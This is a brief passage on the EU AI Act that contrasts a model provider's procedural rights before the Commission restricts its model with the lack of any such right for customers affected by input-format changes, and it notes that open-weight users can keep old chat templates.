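The EU AI Act gives a provider procedural rights when the Commission considers restricting its model, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A customer whose software stops working after the provider changes its input format has no comparable right to a hearing.

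People who run open weights can keep using the old chat template file if a provider publishes a new one they dislike.
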